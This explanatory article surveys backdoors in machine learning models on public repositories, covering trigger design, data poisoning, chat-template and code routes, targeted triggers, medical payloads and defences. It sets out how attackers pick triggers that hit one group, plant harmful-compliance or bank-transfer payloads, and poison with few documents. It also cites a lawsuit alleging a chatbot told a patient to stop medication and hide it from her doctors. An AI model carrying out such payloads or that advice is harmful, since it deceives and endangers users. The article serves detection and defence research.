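# Targeted backdoors in machine learning models and how to detect them in public repositories

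## What is a model backdoor, and how does it reach a public repository?

A backdoor in a machine learning model is a hidden behaviour that someone deliberately added and that appears only when the input meets a condition they chose. The condition is called the trigger, and the behaviour it activates is called the payload. A trigger can be a phrase, a sticker on a road sign, a language, a voice or a whole topic. On all other inputs the model works as its users expect, so ordinary testing does not reveal the backdoor.

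Most people who work with open models download them already trained from a public repository, or model hub, such as Hugging Face, where anyone can upload or download models. Whoever downloads a backdoored model gets the backdoor too. Some backdoors could affect any user, but a targeted backdoor has a trigger or payload designed for one field, task, group or person, and most of the model's users may never activate it.

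### An example with capital cities

*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) describes a small example, in which small open language models were fine-tuned on questions about capitals. People often include a guess in such a question, for example by asking for the capital of Peru and adding that they think it is Quito. Khilar trained the model to answer Lima regardless, except in one out of every eight training examples. In those, the phrase "Quartz ledger:" preceded the question, and the target answer agreed with the user's guess, right or wrong. After this training, the model answers Lima when the question appears without the phrase and Quito when the phrase precedes it.

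The phrase is the trigger and the agreement is the payload. Khilar also included decoys, which share part of the trigger's wording but lead to honest answers, so that a method for finding the trigger could not pass the test just by detecting that some opening phrase was special. Guessing the trigger from outside the model is impractical because there are almost 6 × 10¹⁸ possible strings of its length. The model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the trigger is four tokens long, drawn from a vocabulary of 49,152.

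Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, put the same idea into a formula. Write x for the input, y for the output and T for the trigger. The backdoored model then follows

p(y | x) = p_t(y | x) if T is in x,
p(y | x) = p_b(y | x) otherwise.

Here p_b is the baseline behaviour and p_t is the behaviour the attacker wants, both expressed as probability distributions over outputs. For the question about Peru, p_b puts most of its probability on Lima and p_t puts most of its probability on Quito. A payload can be a fixed sentence, but it can also be a general behaviour such as "agree with the user", where the output depends on the question.

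Real models do not switch between normal and backdoored behavior as cleanly as in the formula. Bullwinkel and colleagues backdoored several language models with a five-token trigger, then tested them with random subsets of those tokens. In the smallest model, gemma-3-270m, a single token set off the payload about half the time. Phi-4-mini was less susceptible to partial triggers, and the researchers saw no clear pattern by model size or training method. A description of a backdoor therefore needs to include how often full and partial triggers activate it, as well as a definition.

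The attack success rate is the share of inputs with the trigger on which the payload appears. Khilar measured it on 96 questions that began with the trigger phrase and contained a wrong guess, and a working backdoor scored close to 1.00. Clean accuracy is the model's accuracy on inputs without the trigger. It was about 0.88 on 96 such questions, roughly the same as before the poisoning. An attacker wants a high attack success rate and unchanged clean accuracy, since an owner would notice a drop in accuracy.

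The false activation rate is the share of inputs without the trigger on which the payload still appears. In the capitals example, it is how often the model repeats a wrong guess when nobody typed the phrase. Clean accuracy limits this rate. If 88% of the answers are right, at most 12% can be repeated wrong guesses, and some of those will be ordinary mistakes that a clean model would also make. A test of 96 questions is too small to detect rare failures reliably. If the true rate were one in a thousand, about nine in ten such tests would show no false activations.

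The rate also depends on which trigger-free inputs the tester picks, since a backdoor may stay inactive on ordinary text but respond to phrases that resemble its trigger. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, measure this separately as near-trigger accuracy, the share of inputs with a look-alike trigger that do not produce the payload. It remained high in their fine-tuning experiments, which seems slightly at odds with the loose triggers that Bullwinkel and colleagues saw. Both groups tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, so the choice of model cannot fully explain the difference. But their payloads differed, and so did their tests. Bullwinkel and colleagues tried fragments of the real trigger, while Souly and colleagues tried a distinct trigger that only looked similar.

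### BadNets

*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) demonstrated backdoors of this kind in image classifiers before today's language models existed. Many users had by then begun to train their networks through cloud services or to start from someone else's pre-trained model. The paper defines a trigger broadly, as any property of the input that the attacker chooses. When an input has that property, the backdoored network gives a different answer from an honestly trained one. The property could be the presence of a phrase, but it could also be the input's topic or language, so the definition allows for semantic triggers, which depend on what an input means rather than on an exact string.

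Gu and colleagues first experimented with handwritten digits. The trigger was one bright pixel in a corner of the image that is otherwise always dark, and the payload was a wrong digit. They tried all 90 pairings of a true digit with a false one. The network's error on clean images rose by at most 0.17 percentage points, and at most 0.09% of the marked images failed to produce the attacker's digit. A user who checked the network on clean validation images would have accepted it.

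The second experiment used photographs of American traffic signs. The trigger was a yellow square or a picture of a bomb or a flower, each about the size of a Post-it note. Depending on the trigger, the backdoored networks classified between 90% and 94% of marked stop signs as speed-limit signs. Their average accuracy on clean signs was between 87.1% and 90.2%, compared with 90.0% for a network without a backdoor. The researchers also photographed a stop sign near their office with a real yellow note stuck on it, and the network classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

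In the last experiment by Gu and colleagues, an attacker uploads the backdoored American network to a repository, and an unsuspecting user downloads it and retrains its final layers on clean pictures of Swedish signs. The retrained network correctly classified 74.9% of clean Swedish signs and 61.6% of marked ones. A network without the backdoor, retrained the same way, scored 72.7% and 70.2%. So part of the backdoor survived, but it was much weaker. A strengthened version lowered accuracy on marked signs to 45.1%, but it also lowered accuracy on clean signs to 68.3%, which a careful user might have noticed. Because the user left the network's earlier layers unchanged, the backdoor could survive more easily than it would have under full retraining.

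To create a backdoor, an attacker changes the network itself and can choose a trigger that suits the circumstances. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to fool a network, and it exploits errors that remain after training no one has tampered with.

### Weights, code and configuration

A model download from a repository usually contains the weights, which are the large tables of numbers that training produced, and text files that specify how other software should use the model. It may also contain program code. Each of these can contain something harmful, and a headline about "malicious models" on a hub may refer to any of them.

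In a post about research by Bullwinkel and colleagues, Microsoft distinguishes tampered code from what it calls model poisoning, where the attacker's behaviour is encoded in the weights. Khilar's capitals model is an example of model poisoning. The association between phrase and payload is spread across the model's weights, which are numbers like those of any other model, so there is no malicious instruction for a programmer to find.

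Harmful code works like any other malware. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting* (Siddiq, Romel and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways it can arrive. The first is pickle, a Python format for saving objects, which can run commands when a program opens the file. The second is custom code. Models with an unusual design often need their own Python files, which run on the user's computer with the user's privileges once the user has agreed to trust them. The researchers found custom code in 36,697 Hugging Face repositories, or 1.74% of the total, and much of this code has a legitimate purpose. Malicious code runs when the user loads the model, without a trigger phrase, and typically targets the computer and its passwords rather than the model's answers.

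A backdoor in the configuration is easier to overlook. A chat model normally comes with a chat template, a short program that formats the conversation before the model reads it. Someone who alters the template can add an instruction to every conversation, or only to those that contain a certain word. To the user, the result could look exactly like Khilar's backdoor, where the model is right about Peru until a particular phrase appears. But the weights would be clean, and restoring the original template would fix the problem.

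Backdoors in code and backdoors in weights require different inspections. A malware scanner looks for dangerous commands, which poisoned weights don't contain. File formats that hold only numbers, such as safetensors, keep code out of the weight file, but the numbers can still encode a backdoor.

### Base models, fine-tunes and adapters

Hugging Face's models page listed 2,977,069 models in mid-June 2026, up from the 2,107,935 that Siddiq and colleagues counted in January. Their study also counted 192,556 repositories on OpenCSG, 68,736 on ModelScope, 26 on PyTorch Hub and 16 on OpenMMLab. Both companies and hobbyists contribute to this growth. Baidu released nothing on Hugging Face in 2024 and more than 100 items in 2025, according to the site's spring report on open source (Hugging Face, 2026).

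These totals include modified versions of existing models, so the number of separately trained networks is below three million. Most of the expense is in training a base model, the original that others build on. A fine-tune is a version that somebody has trained further, for instance on medical questions or a particular language. An adapter is a small file of weights that changes a base model's behaviour when the user loads the two together, so its author can share the changes without sharing the whole model. Many repositories also hold quantized builds, whose weights someone has rounded to lower precision so that the model fits on a smaller machine.

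According to a 2026 Hugging Face report quoted by Constellation Research, Alibaba's Qwen model family has 151,448 derivatives, and Google's models have 82,506. Roughly 180 to 210 new Qwen derivative repositories appeared a day in the first seven months of 2026. The third-largest source of derivatives was Unsloth, a community account that publishes quantized builds and versions ready for fine-tuning.

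An attacker can use this structure by planting a backdoor in either a popular base model or a derivative. A backdoor in a base model may pass, at least in part, to models that other people build from it, as the Swedish traffic signs suggest. A backdoor in a derivative takes less training, because the attacker starts from a good model and does only the last bit. The attacker also does not need to train all of the model's weights. Bullwinkel and colleagues planted working backdoors that way, but also with LoRA, a common method of producing adapters.

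### Routes into a repository

The simplest way to get a backdoored model into a public repository is to upload it directly. An attacker with full control over training can build the backdoor into a model that does something useful, then publish it. If the model serves a narrow purpose, the attacker can also partly influence who downloads it. An attacker can do the same with a fine-tune or an adapter, naming the base model truthfully and delivering the promised improvement while leaving the backdoor out of the description.

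Attackers can also exploit the reputation of an existing model or maintainer. Siddiq and colleagues describe an attacker who downloads a harmless model, alters it and uploads the result to a separate repository as an improved or compatible version. Such copies do not stand out, because republishing is normal on these sites and community conversions routinely keep the original model's name. An attacker who hijacks a trusted maintainer's account can replace files in the genuine repository, where the download count and verified badge make them look trustworthy. An attacker can also tamper with a mirror or a stored copy, so that users receive an altered model while the original stays clean. Siddiq and colleagues worked out these scenarios for harmful code, but an attacker could deliver poisoned weights in the same ways.

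In the remaining case, the uploader is honest but has unknowingly trained the model on poisoned data. Language models learn from huge collections of web pages, so an attacker can publish poisoned pages and hope that a developer collects them. A developer may also fine-tune a model on a poisoned dataset. Checking the uploader's identity does not help, because the resulting model has a reputable author and a true description. How realistic this attack is depends largely on how much poisoned text the attacker needs.

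### How many poisoned documents it takes

Earlier studies usually measured the amount of poisoned data as a percentage of the training data, for example 0.1%. If an attacker needs a fixed percentage, larger models are harder to poison because they train on more text. For a model that trains on 260 billion tokens, 0.1% is about 155,000 documents of the length that Souly and colleagues used. Their group, which included researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, asked whether the number of poisoned documents might matter more than the percentage.

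The researchers trained language models from scratch with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (a parameter is one adjustable number in the network, in practice a weight). They trained each size on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a common rule for using computing power efficiently, and also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through each training set. They repeated every combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

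The researchers deliberately chose a simple payload, which was to make the model produce gibberish after the trigger phrase. Gibberish is easy to measure in a model that has had no further training, using perplexity, a number that is high when text is hard to predict. The researchers compared the models' output on 300 test prompts with and without the trigger, and counted a perplexity increase of more than 50 as a success.

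The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, raising perplexity by more than 200 by the end of training. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the 13-billion-parameter model. The attack worked on the largest model even though it had seen over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate by Nicholas Carlini and others that an attacker could manipulate enough of Wikipedia to poison about 0.27% of a typical training collection, well over a thousand times the share that sufficed for the 13-billion-parameter model.

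Other experiments in the paper make it less likely that the result applies only to backdoors that produce gibberish. The researchers resumed training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, and taught it to switch from English to German when the trigger appeared. Success again depended on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share of the data, which varied from 0.1% to 5%. They also fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a model already trained as an assistant, to comply with harmful requests when the trigger was present. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to the attack's success.

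Extrapolating from these results requires some caution. The payloads are simple, and Souly and colleagues leave open whether a more complex one, such as a harmful action by an AI agent in a particular situation, would need more examples. The largest model they trained from scratch has 13 billion parameters, while Hugging Face lists one with 1.1 trillion. Further training on clean text also weakened the German backdoor, at a rate that depended on how the poisoned examples had been added to the data.

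After this first stage, developers normally train a language model further to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests before releasing it. The biggest gap is that Souly and colleagues did not test whether a backdoor from poisoned web text would survive this later training. Earlier evidence is mixed. One study found that gibberish backdoors did survive in models of up to 7 billion parameters. The Sleeper Agents experiments of 2024 found that backdoors were more persistent in larger models, but the researchers had added those backdoors after the first stage. An attacker who uploads a model directly can avoid this later training by adding the backdoor last.

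## How does a backdoor single out one group of users?

The trigger determines whom a backdoor harms. Khilar's capitals model harms only people who type "Quartz ledger:" before their question, which nobody does by accident. Such a backdoor is useful only to an attacker who can get the phrase into the model's input, for example by typing it or hiding it in a document the model will read. To harm ordinary users, the attacker needs a trigger that those users supply themselves.

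An attacker who picks such a trigger has to balance specificity, meaning that people outside the intended group do not set it off, with prevalence, meaning that people inside the group set it off in ordinary use. Khilar's phrase is almost perfectly specific, but its prevalence is close to zero. A very common word would be prevalent but not specific. *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (Fogel, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a coding assistant that adds password-stealing code whenever a natural phrase appears in a task description. Its victims would be developers who happen to use that phrase. That backdoor is in the chat template rather than the weights, but the attacker has the same choice of trigger in both cases.

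Many attackers would want a trigger that rarely appears in ordinary use. In *The Model Plants the Trigger* (2026), the trigger is a word that the model itself writes after a user's questions lead it to do so. The researchers chose a word that was rare in three collections of chats, so that ordinary users would not activate the backdoor by accident. The attacker behind a targeted backdoor, however, wants ordinary users in the target group to activate it.

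### One class of images

An image classifier sorts pictures into classes, such as types of road sign or the names of people. The trigger for a simple backdoor works on any picture, but the trigger for a source-specific backdoor works only on pictures from a class the attacker chose. *One-to-Multiple Clean-Label Image Camouflage (OmClic) based Backdoor Attack on Deep Learning* (2023) gives an example from face recognition in which the trigger is a pair of sunglasses. The model identifies person A as person D when A wears them, but still recognises person B when B wears them.

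A targeted backdoor can also affect people outside the chosen group. In *Demon in the Variant* (2019), 2.1% of an image classifier's training data was contaminated. The classifier gave the attacker's label to 97% of images from the chosen class that carried the trigger, but also to 12.1% of such images from other classes. An attacker can reduce this second number by training on more counterexamples, such as correctly labelled pictures of other people in the sunglasses. But in the face recognition study, more counterexamples also made the backdoor less reliable on person A, and success ranged from 75.8% to 97.2%.

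Source-specific backdoors were a problem for early defences, most of which assumed that the trigger would work on any input. *Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures* (2022) describes most countermeasures of the time as ineffective against them. These backdoors are limited as a way of choosing victims, though, because person A still has to put on the sunglasses. The backdoor will fire often only if A already wears a similar pair.

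### A topic

Users bring a topic to the model themselves. Yan, Yadav and colleagues (2023), in *Backdooring Instruction-Tuned Large Language Models with Virtual Prompt Injection*, built backdoors that make a model answer as if the user had added a sentence of the attacker's choosing. Write x for the user's instruction, p for the attacker's sentence (the "virtual prompt") and X_t for the set of all instructions on the chosen topic. The backdoored model M then follows

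M(x) = response to x with p added, if x is in X_t,
M(x) = response to x, otherwise.

The attacker can't list every instruction in X_t, so they define the set by a description, such as "discussing Joe Biden". A question about Biden's health care plan is in the set even if the attacker never thought of it. The sentence p does not appear anywhere in the conversation, so a user who inspects the full prompt will find nothing wrong.

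Yan and colleagues tested this on Alpaca 7B, an early instruction-following model, by poisoning 520 of its 52,000 training examples to make its answers about a topic more negative. They asked 200 open-ended questions on each topic and used ChatGPT to judge the tone of the answers. The share of negative answers rose from 0% to 44.5% for Joe Biden, from 6% to 72% for OpenAI and from 10% to 32% for abortion. An unpoisoned Alpaca that received the attacker's sentence openly gave negative answers about Biden only 11% of the time.

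The model's answers to general instructions were about as good as before. Its answers about Biden fell from 7.3 to 5.3 on a ten-point quality scale, so an owner who tested that topic might have noticed a change. But when the researchers read the answers, they found the bias hard to identify without consulting other sources. They also found that filtering the training data by quality was an effective defence, which helps a developer who is about to train on somebody else's dataset but not a person who downloads only the finished model.

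*Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (Das, Chantasantitam and colleagues, 2026) assumes that the attacker is the model's builder, who can poison any amount of the training data and then upload the model. It uses the same three topics to compare topic triggers with inserted-word triggers on Llama-2-7b-chat, an open chat model. GPT-5-nano scored how negative each answer was, and the scores were converted to a scale from 0 to 1. The results are average scores, so they are not comparable with the percentages above.

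The clean model scored 0.13. Inserted-word triggers averaged between 0.17 and 0.22. Virtual prompt injection scored 0.37 with one form of training data and 0.48 with another. Das and colleagues conclude that topic triggers are generally better at making a model negative, but the quality of the training answers may account for much of the difference. The virtual prompt injection models were trained on answers by GPT-4, while all the others were trained on Llama's own, weaker answers. Ordinary fine-tuning with a topic trigger averaged 0.21, about the same as inserted words, although it did much better when the researchers poisoned all of the training data. No method made the model much more positive than it already was.

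Das and colleagues also tried two defences:

- CROW fine-tunes the suspicious model so that its internal activity changes more consistently from layer to layer. It weakened the inserted-word backdoors but left virtual prompt injection at 0.39 and 0.44. It also lowered those models' scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, from 0.46 to 0.40 and 0.33. In one model, negativity towards Biden actually rose after the treatment, from 0.45 to 0.67.
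- CleanGen runs a clean reference model next to the suspicious one and replaces words that the suspicious model finds unusually likely. This brought every average down to 0.13 or 0.14 without harming the virtual prompt injection models' MMLU scores. The user needs a trustworthy reference model, however, and enough memory to run both.

Das and colleagues did not measure how often the negative tone spread to other subjects, so their results provide little evidence about specificity. A suitable test would use the same kinds of questions about a different subject, like the contrast set that Yan and colleagues wrote.

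A backdoor aimed at one group may also affect similar users, because topics have no exact boundaries. One model in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) had a backdoor for users who sounded obsessed with Harry Potter. Its training had included near-misses with ordinary answers, but traces of the backdoor still appeared when users mentioned Harry Potter calmly or were obsessed with another franchise. Such a trigger is also harder for a tester to reconstruct, because it isn't an exact string. Another backdoor in the same work responded to users in acute emotional distress, so an attacker can select people by their state of mind as well as by their interests.

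### A language

*BadLingual* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses the user's language as the trigger, whereas in Souly and colleagues' German backdoor the language was the payload. A model with the *BadLingual* backdoor answers normally in most languages but misbehaves when somebody writes in, say, German. The payload was either an insulting claim about the people who speak that language or a fixed answer to multiple-choice questions.

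Language is a good trigger by both of the attacker's criteria. German speakers write in German without prompting, and people who don't know German are unlikely to write in it. The simplest version of the attack succeeded more than 90% of the time in most tests across 15 languages. Wang and colleagues report no loss of performance on clean inputs, which they attribute to the small overlap in tokens between languages. The lack of performance loss suggests that false activations were rare, but it is only indirect evidence.

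The backdoor's success rate depended heavily on the task. Wang and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on a set of common-sense questions, with French, German or Italian as the trigger. The simple attack succeeded 96.6% to 97.8% of the time on questions from the same set, 41.6% to 63.0% on school mathematics, and under 6% on questions about everyday physical situations. Its average over six tasks was 37.61%. Wang and colleagues developed a stronger version to fix this and report an improvement of up to 37.35%.

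A tester could try every language a model supports, but not all 6 × 10¹⁸ strings in Khilar's example. However, a tester who tried Italian only on the physical questions would probably have concluded that the model was fine.

Wang and colleagues compare their method with twelve earlier attacks, including virtual prompt injection, and say that none of them can target a specific group. That seems too strong, since a topic can also select a group if one kind of person asks about it much more than others do. Language is also an imperfect marker, because the backdoor misses a German speaker who writes to the model in English and affects a student practising German.

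### Several cues at once

An attacker can narrow the group further by requiring two conditions together. *Composite Backdoor Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Huang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) studied this with pairs of ordinary words, where one word had to appear in the instruction and the other in the text it referred to. In one experiment, the model was asked to name the emotion in a message, and the payload was the answer "joy".

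With 3% of the training data poisoned, LLaMA-7B gave the attacker's chosen answer every time both trigger words were in place. When a word was missing or in the wrong position, it wrongly gave that answer on at most 2.06% of prompts. A version without the backdoor made the same mistake on 2.17% to 2.97% of these prompts, so the backdoor added no visible false activations.

A composite trigger can be much less specific than its definition implies, because models do not always learn that both cues are necessary. When Huang and colleagues poisoned 1% of the data, the backdoor in LLaMA-30B activated 50.77% of the time when both words were present and 39.38% of the time when only one was.

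None of the three defences tested worked well. ONION, which looks for words that make a sentence less predictable, removed none of the trigger words from the instructions and 12.1% of those from the accompanying text. IMBERT looks for words that get suspicious amounts of the model's attention, but the attack still succeeded more than 95% of the time. STRIP, tested on a model that also accepts pictures, blends other images into the input and checks whether the answer stays the same. It caught fewer than 30% of the triggered inputs at a setting where it wrongly flagged 10% of the clean ones.

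The words in these experiments were arbitrary, so few real users would have typed both. But Huang and colleagues raise two risks they did not test. One of the cues could be a language, so that the backdoor affects only its speakers, or the name of a voice assistant, which would confine the backdoor to models running inside that product.

Requiring two natural cues makes the group much smaller. Suppose that 5% of a model's conversations are in Italian and 2% are about a certain medicine. If the two are unrelated, only 0.1% of conversations meet both conditions. The backdoor then doesn't activate for most people outside the target group, but it also misses an Italian patient who asks about the medicine in English. Similarly, in *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026), false activations of keyword triggers in AI agents fell from about 1% with one keyword to 0.2–0.3% with two.

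### One person's voice

The narrowest trigger so far is a single person's voice. Earlier audio backdoors generally required somebody to play a sound near the victim or alter the recording. *You Are the Trigger* (Krčo, Dodd and colleagues, 2026) builds backdoors that respond to the target's normal speech. The attacker needs some public recordings of the target and access to the model during fine-tuning, but not to anything the target says later.

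Most experiments used the actor Judi Dench's voice. The payload replaced whatever she said with a fixed phrase. The researchers tested each model on 190 real clips of her from recording sessions they had not used in training, along with clips of other people. They repeated the training three times and averaged the results.

| Model | Success on the target's voice | False activations on other speakers | False activations on FLEURS |
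|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper-medium | 90.2% | 1.7% | 0% |
| Parakeet | 97.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni 3B | 77.4% | 3.8% | 26.1% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni 7B | 92.4% | 3.8% | 19.5% |

Whisper and Parakeet are transcription models, while the Qwen2.5-Omni models are language models that take in audio directly. The first column of false activations comes from the collection of recordings that also supplied Dench's voice. FLEURS is a separate speech benchmark that the researchers kept out of training. The Qwen models look only slightly less selective than Whisper on the first collection, but on FLEURS they produced the payload for roughly a fifth to a quarter of clips, none of which were of Dench. The 3B model's result also varied widely between training runs. Krčo and colleagues suggest that these models lose selectivity because they respond to a text prompt as well as the audio, and because the fine-tuning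 overwrites part of what they had learned.

These results required only two minutes of real audio of Dench, which the researchers supplemented with synthetic speech. Using four or six minutes made almost no difference. Many people could therefore be targeted, since a typical interview or conference talk is longer than two minutes. However, Dench was an easy target. With four other actors, average success on Whisper-medium was between 49.9% and 67.7%. On Qwen2.5-Omni 7B, it averaged 20.5% for those four, compared with 92.4% for Dench.

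Voices similar to the target's sometimes triggered the backdoor too. When the target was Naomi Watts, Whisper-medium produced the payload on 10.9% of clips from the 16 speakers whose voices were closest to hers. With Dench as the target, the larger Whisper model succeeded 99.5% of the time, but its false activation rate among similar voices was 7.2%, compared with 2.8% for the medium model. On the larger model, all the false activations among speakers with Dench's accent came from two people, who triggered the backdoor in 22 of their combined 40 clips.

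Background noise reduced the backdoor's success rate on Whisper-medium to 81.4%, and moderate echo reduced it to 83.5%. Telephone-quality audio reduced it to 53.2%, though results for that condition varied very widely between training runs.

Other payloads would be harder to notice than a fixed phrase. In one experiment, Whisper-medium was supposed to reverse the meaning of Dench's sentences by adding or removing a "not". This worked in 35.0% of suitable clips, but the model also became considerably worse at transcribing everybody else. In another, the model added a request for a bank transfer to the transcripts of 93.2% of her clips. The researchers passed altered transcripts to AI agents in a simulated bank, and between 47.9% and 82.3% of those tested led to a transfer, depending on the agent. Someone who read such a transcript would see the request but could not tell from the text that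 the voice had caused it.

Further training on clean speech was the most effective defence. Krčo and colleagues tested it with two of the other actors as targets. On Whisper-medium, the attack's success rate fell from 55.4% and 66.4% to at most 2.3%, even when the clean data contained no recordings of the target. They therefore describe the attack as limited to models that people use without further training. This is too optimistic, because in their own tests of Qwen2.5-Omni 3B, training on one clean dataset only reduced the average success rate from 46.5% to 32.5%. Only clean data that included the target's voice removed the backdoor for both actors, and an owner who does not know the target cannot know whose voice to include.

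The researchers also tested software that disguises a speaker's voice before the audio reaches the model. It made the original backdoors much less successful, but an attacker who had prepared for this defence regained most of the effect.

### How precisely can a trigger select a group?

These studies measured false activations on different kinds of outsiders, so their percentages cannot be ranked against each other. The 12.1% for the image classifier came from pictures that already carried the trigger. Huang and colleagues used prompts with incomplete or misplaced cues. The 1.7% for Whisper came from speakers with no particular resemblance to Dench. Selection was less precise when researchers tested outsiders who resembled the target, such as speakers with voices close to Naomi Watts's. An attacker can therefore separate a group from the general public more easily than from people who closely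 resemble its members.

The size of the group matters as well. Let g be the share of a model's uses that come from the intended victims, s the success rate on them and f the false activation rate on everybody else. The share of all activations that reach the intended victims is

gs / (gs + (1 − g)f).

For Whisper-medium, s = 0.902 and f = 0.017. If Dench makes half of the recordings on a device, 98% of the activations will be on her speech. If she makes one in a thousand of the recordings that a large transcription service handles, only about 5% will be on her speech, and the rest will affect other people. The true share may be higher, because Whisper-medium had no false activations on the three speech benchmarks. Parakeet had a success rate of 97.0%, and its false activation rate on one benchmark was 0.11%. At those rates, slightly under half of the activations in the transcription service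 would be on her speech.

This target is so rare that most of the Whisper backdoor's activations would fall on other speakers unless its false activation rate were below about 0.09%, or one in 1,100. The comparison with similar voices used 320 clips for each group of speakers, which is too few to tell whether a backdoor's rate is that low.

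## What has been shown in medicine, programming and AI agents?

An attacker has to choose a payload as well as a trigger. The gibberish in Souly and colleagues' experiments would alert anyone who saw it. An attacker who wants a backdoor to last needs a payload that fits the model's job and looks like a mistake a clean model makes in that job, such as a wrong diagnosis or an insecure line of code.

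Such mistakes are common even without an attack. Khan, Nawaz and colleagues (2026), in *BAPLe++*, report that MedCLIP, a model for chest X-rays, was 82.2% accurate on one set of COVID-19 images, so about one answer in six was wrong. According to CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), the language model DeepSeek-R1 wrote vulnerable code in 19% of tests whose prompts contained no unusual words. A doctor or programmer who catches one such mistake has little reason to suspect an attacker. The pattern appears only when someone compares many answers with and without the trigger.

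*Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures* suggests several payloads for clinical language models, including recommending unsuitable drugs, unnecessary procedures or too little pain relief for one demographic group. These come from a security analysis, not an experiment. Undertreatment of one group would be especially hard to trace to an attacker, because a model trained on biased records could do the same.

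A subtle payload may also be less reliable. In the voice experiments by Krčo and colleagues, reversing the meaning of a sentence worked far less often than producing a fixed phrase.

CrowdStrike tested a model that its developer had already released. All the other experiments in this section used models that researchers had poisoned in a laboratory.

### Medicine

The best-known medical experiment did not use a trigger. *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (Alber, Yang and colleagues, 2025) simulated an attack on The Pile, a large public collection of text for training language models. Replacing 0.001% of the training tokens with medical misinformation made the resulting models more likely to repeat medical errors. Futurism's *Poison the AI Well* describes one case in which 2,000 false articles about vaccines, or one million tokens out of 100 billion, increased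 harmful content by 4.8%.

The models that Alber and colleagues poisoned did as well as clean ones on the public benchmarks that developers normally use for medical language models. The researchers chose which medical topics to poison, and anyone who asked about those topics could receive a harmful answer. These models had learned false statements, whereas the topic backdoors of Yan and colleagues make a model follow a hidden instruction whenever a chosen subject comes up.

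Some false statements are easier for readers to notice than others. NYU Langone, the hospital where Eric Oermann's team did the research, gives the example of a fabricated study on opening a patient's skull without anaesthesia. A surgeon would reject that immediately, but a parent reading a false claim about vaccines might not recognise it.

Alber and colleagues also built a defence that compares a model's statements with a knowledge graph, a database of established relationships, such as those between drugs and diseases. It caught 91.9% of the harmful content. Its precision was 81.3%, according to *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, so nearly one in five of its warnings was a false alarm. Users don't need to know what caused a model's errors, but the method can only check claims that the graph covers.

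Khan and colleagues tested trigger-based backdoors in four models that classify chest X-rays or tissue slides. These models compare an image with a short description of each possible class and choose the best match. Users can improve the results without changing the model's weights by training a "prompt", here a short sequence of numbers that goes in front of each class name. The backdoor is in this prompt, which an attacker could share on a public repository as a small file, much like an adapter. A hospital could then load the prompt into a clean model.

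The researchers trained each prompt on 32 images per class and poisoned 5% of them, or one or two images per class. The trigger combined a small patch in the corner of the image with noise too faint to see. The attack succeeded on 82.0% to 100% of images with the trigger, and on more than 95% in ten of the twelve model-dataset pairs.

Accuracy on clean images fell by at most three percentage points in eleven of the twelve pairings of model and dataset, and rose in some of them. The exception was MedCLIP on the MIMIC collection of X-rays, where it fell from 58.5% to 47.2%. The figures for unpoisoned prompts come from an earlier paper, so small differences may not mean much.

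A poisoned prompt could also work on a model it was not made for. The success rate of backdoors built for MedCLIP fell by less than ten percentage points on BioMedCLIP, another X-ray model, but those built for BioMedCLIP were considerably weaker on MedCLIP.

As a defence, Khan and colleagues trained a new prompt on clean images while pushing it away from the suspicious one. This reduced the attack's success rate from 99.6% to 5.1% for MedCLIP on the COVID-19 images, but only from 95.5% to 66.6% for the tissue model QuiltNet on one dataset. A hospital with enough clean, labelled images to use this defence could also train its own prompt instead of downloading one.

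This attacker still has to add the trigger to a patient's image, which requires access to the hospital's files or help from someone who has it. *BadToken* (2025) avoids this problem by using a mark that X-rays often already have, the letter "L" that marks the left side. The target was a language model that also accepts images and writes a preliminary diagnosis, and the payload added harmful suggestions to its answer. The researchers built the training set from 2,000 chest X-rays. The payload appeared on 98% of images with the trigger and 2% of clean ones. But they used only 50 images for evaluation, so the 2% is a single image, and the true rate could be anywhere from almost zero to about 10%.

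Because the mark is so common, this backdoor would harm many unrelated patients. It would also be fairly easy to find, since a hospital that tested the model on its own X-rays would probably see the payload early.

Researchers have also planted backdoors in models that read clinical notes. *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes one such attack, BadCLM, which makes the model give a wrong classification. That error could delay treatment for a patient in an emergency.

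*Interactive Backdoor Attacks in LLM-Based Proactive Dialogue Systems* (Xia, Shang and Zhang, 2026) studies psychological counselling, where the payload can extend over a whole conversation. In the paper's scenario, two people, one playing the client and the other the counsellor, contribute training dialogues to a developer. Once a real client uses the trigger, the model steers the conversation towards the attacker's preferred treatment. The simplest version does this in the next reply. Other versions do it gradually, over a planned series of replies or in an open conversation where the client may hesitate or change the subject.

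Xia and colleagues fine-tuned Llama3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2-7B-Instruct on two sets of counselling dialogues. There were less than 10% as many poisoned replies as replies in the clean data. They report that every version of the attack achieved its aims and largely preserved normal performance. The filters they tried on the training data missed nearly all the poisoned dialogues.

A client who received this kind of guidance might think it was just poor counselling. Xia and colleagues cite a lawsuit from October 2026 alleging that ChatGPT guided a patient with epilepsy to stop taking her medication and to hide this from her doctors. If a backdoored model produced a similar conversation, investigators would probably look for an ordinary failure first.

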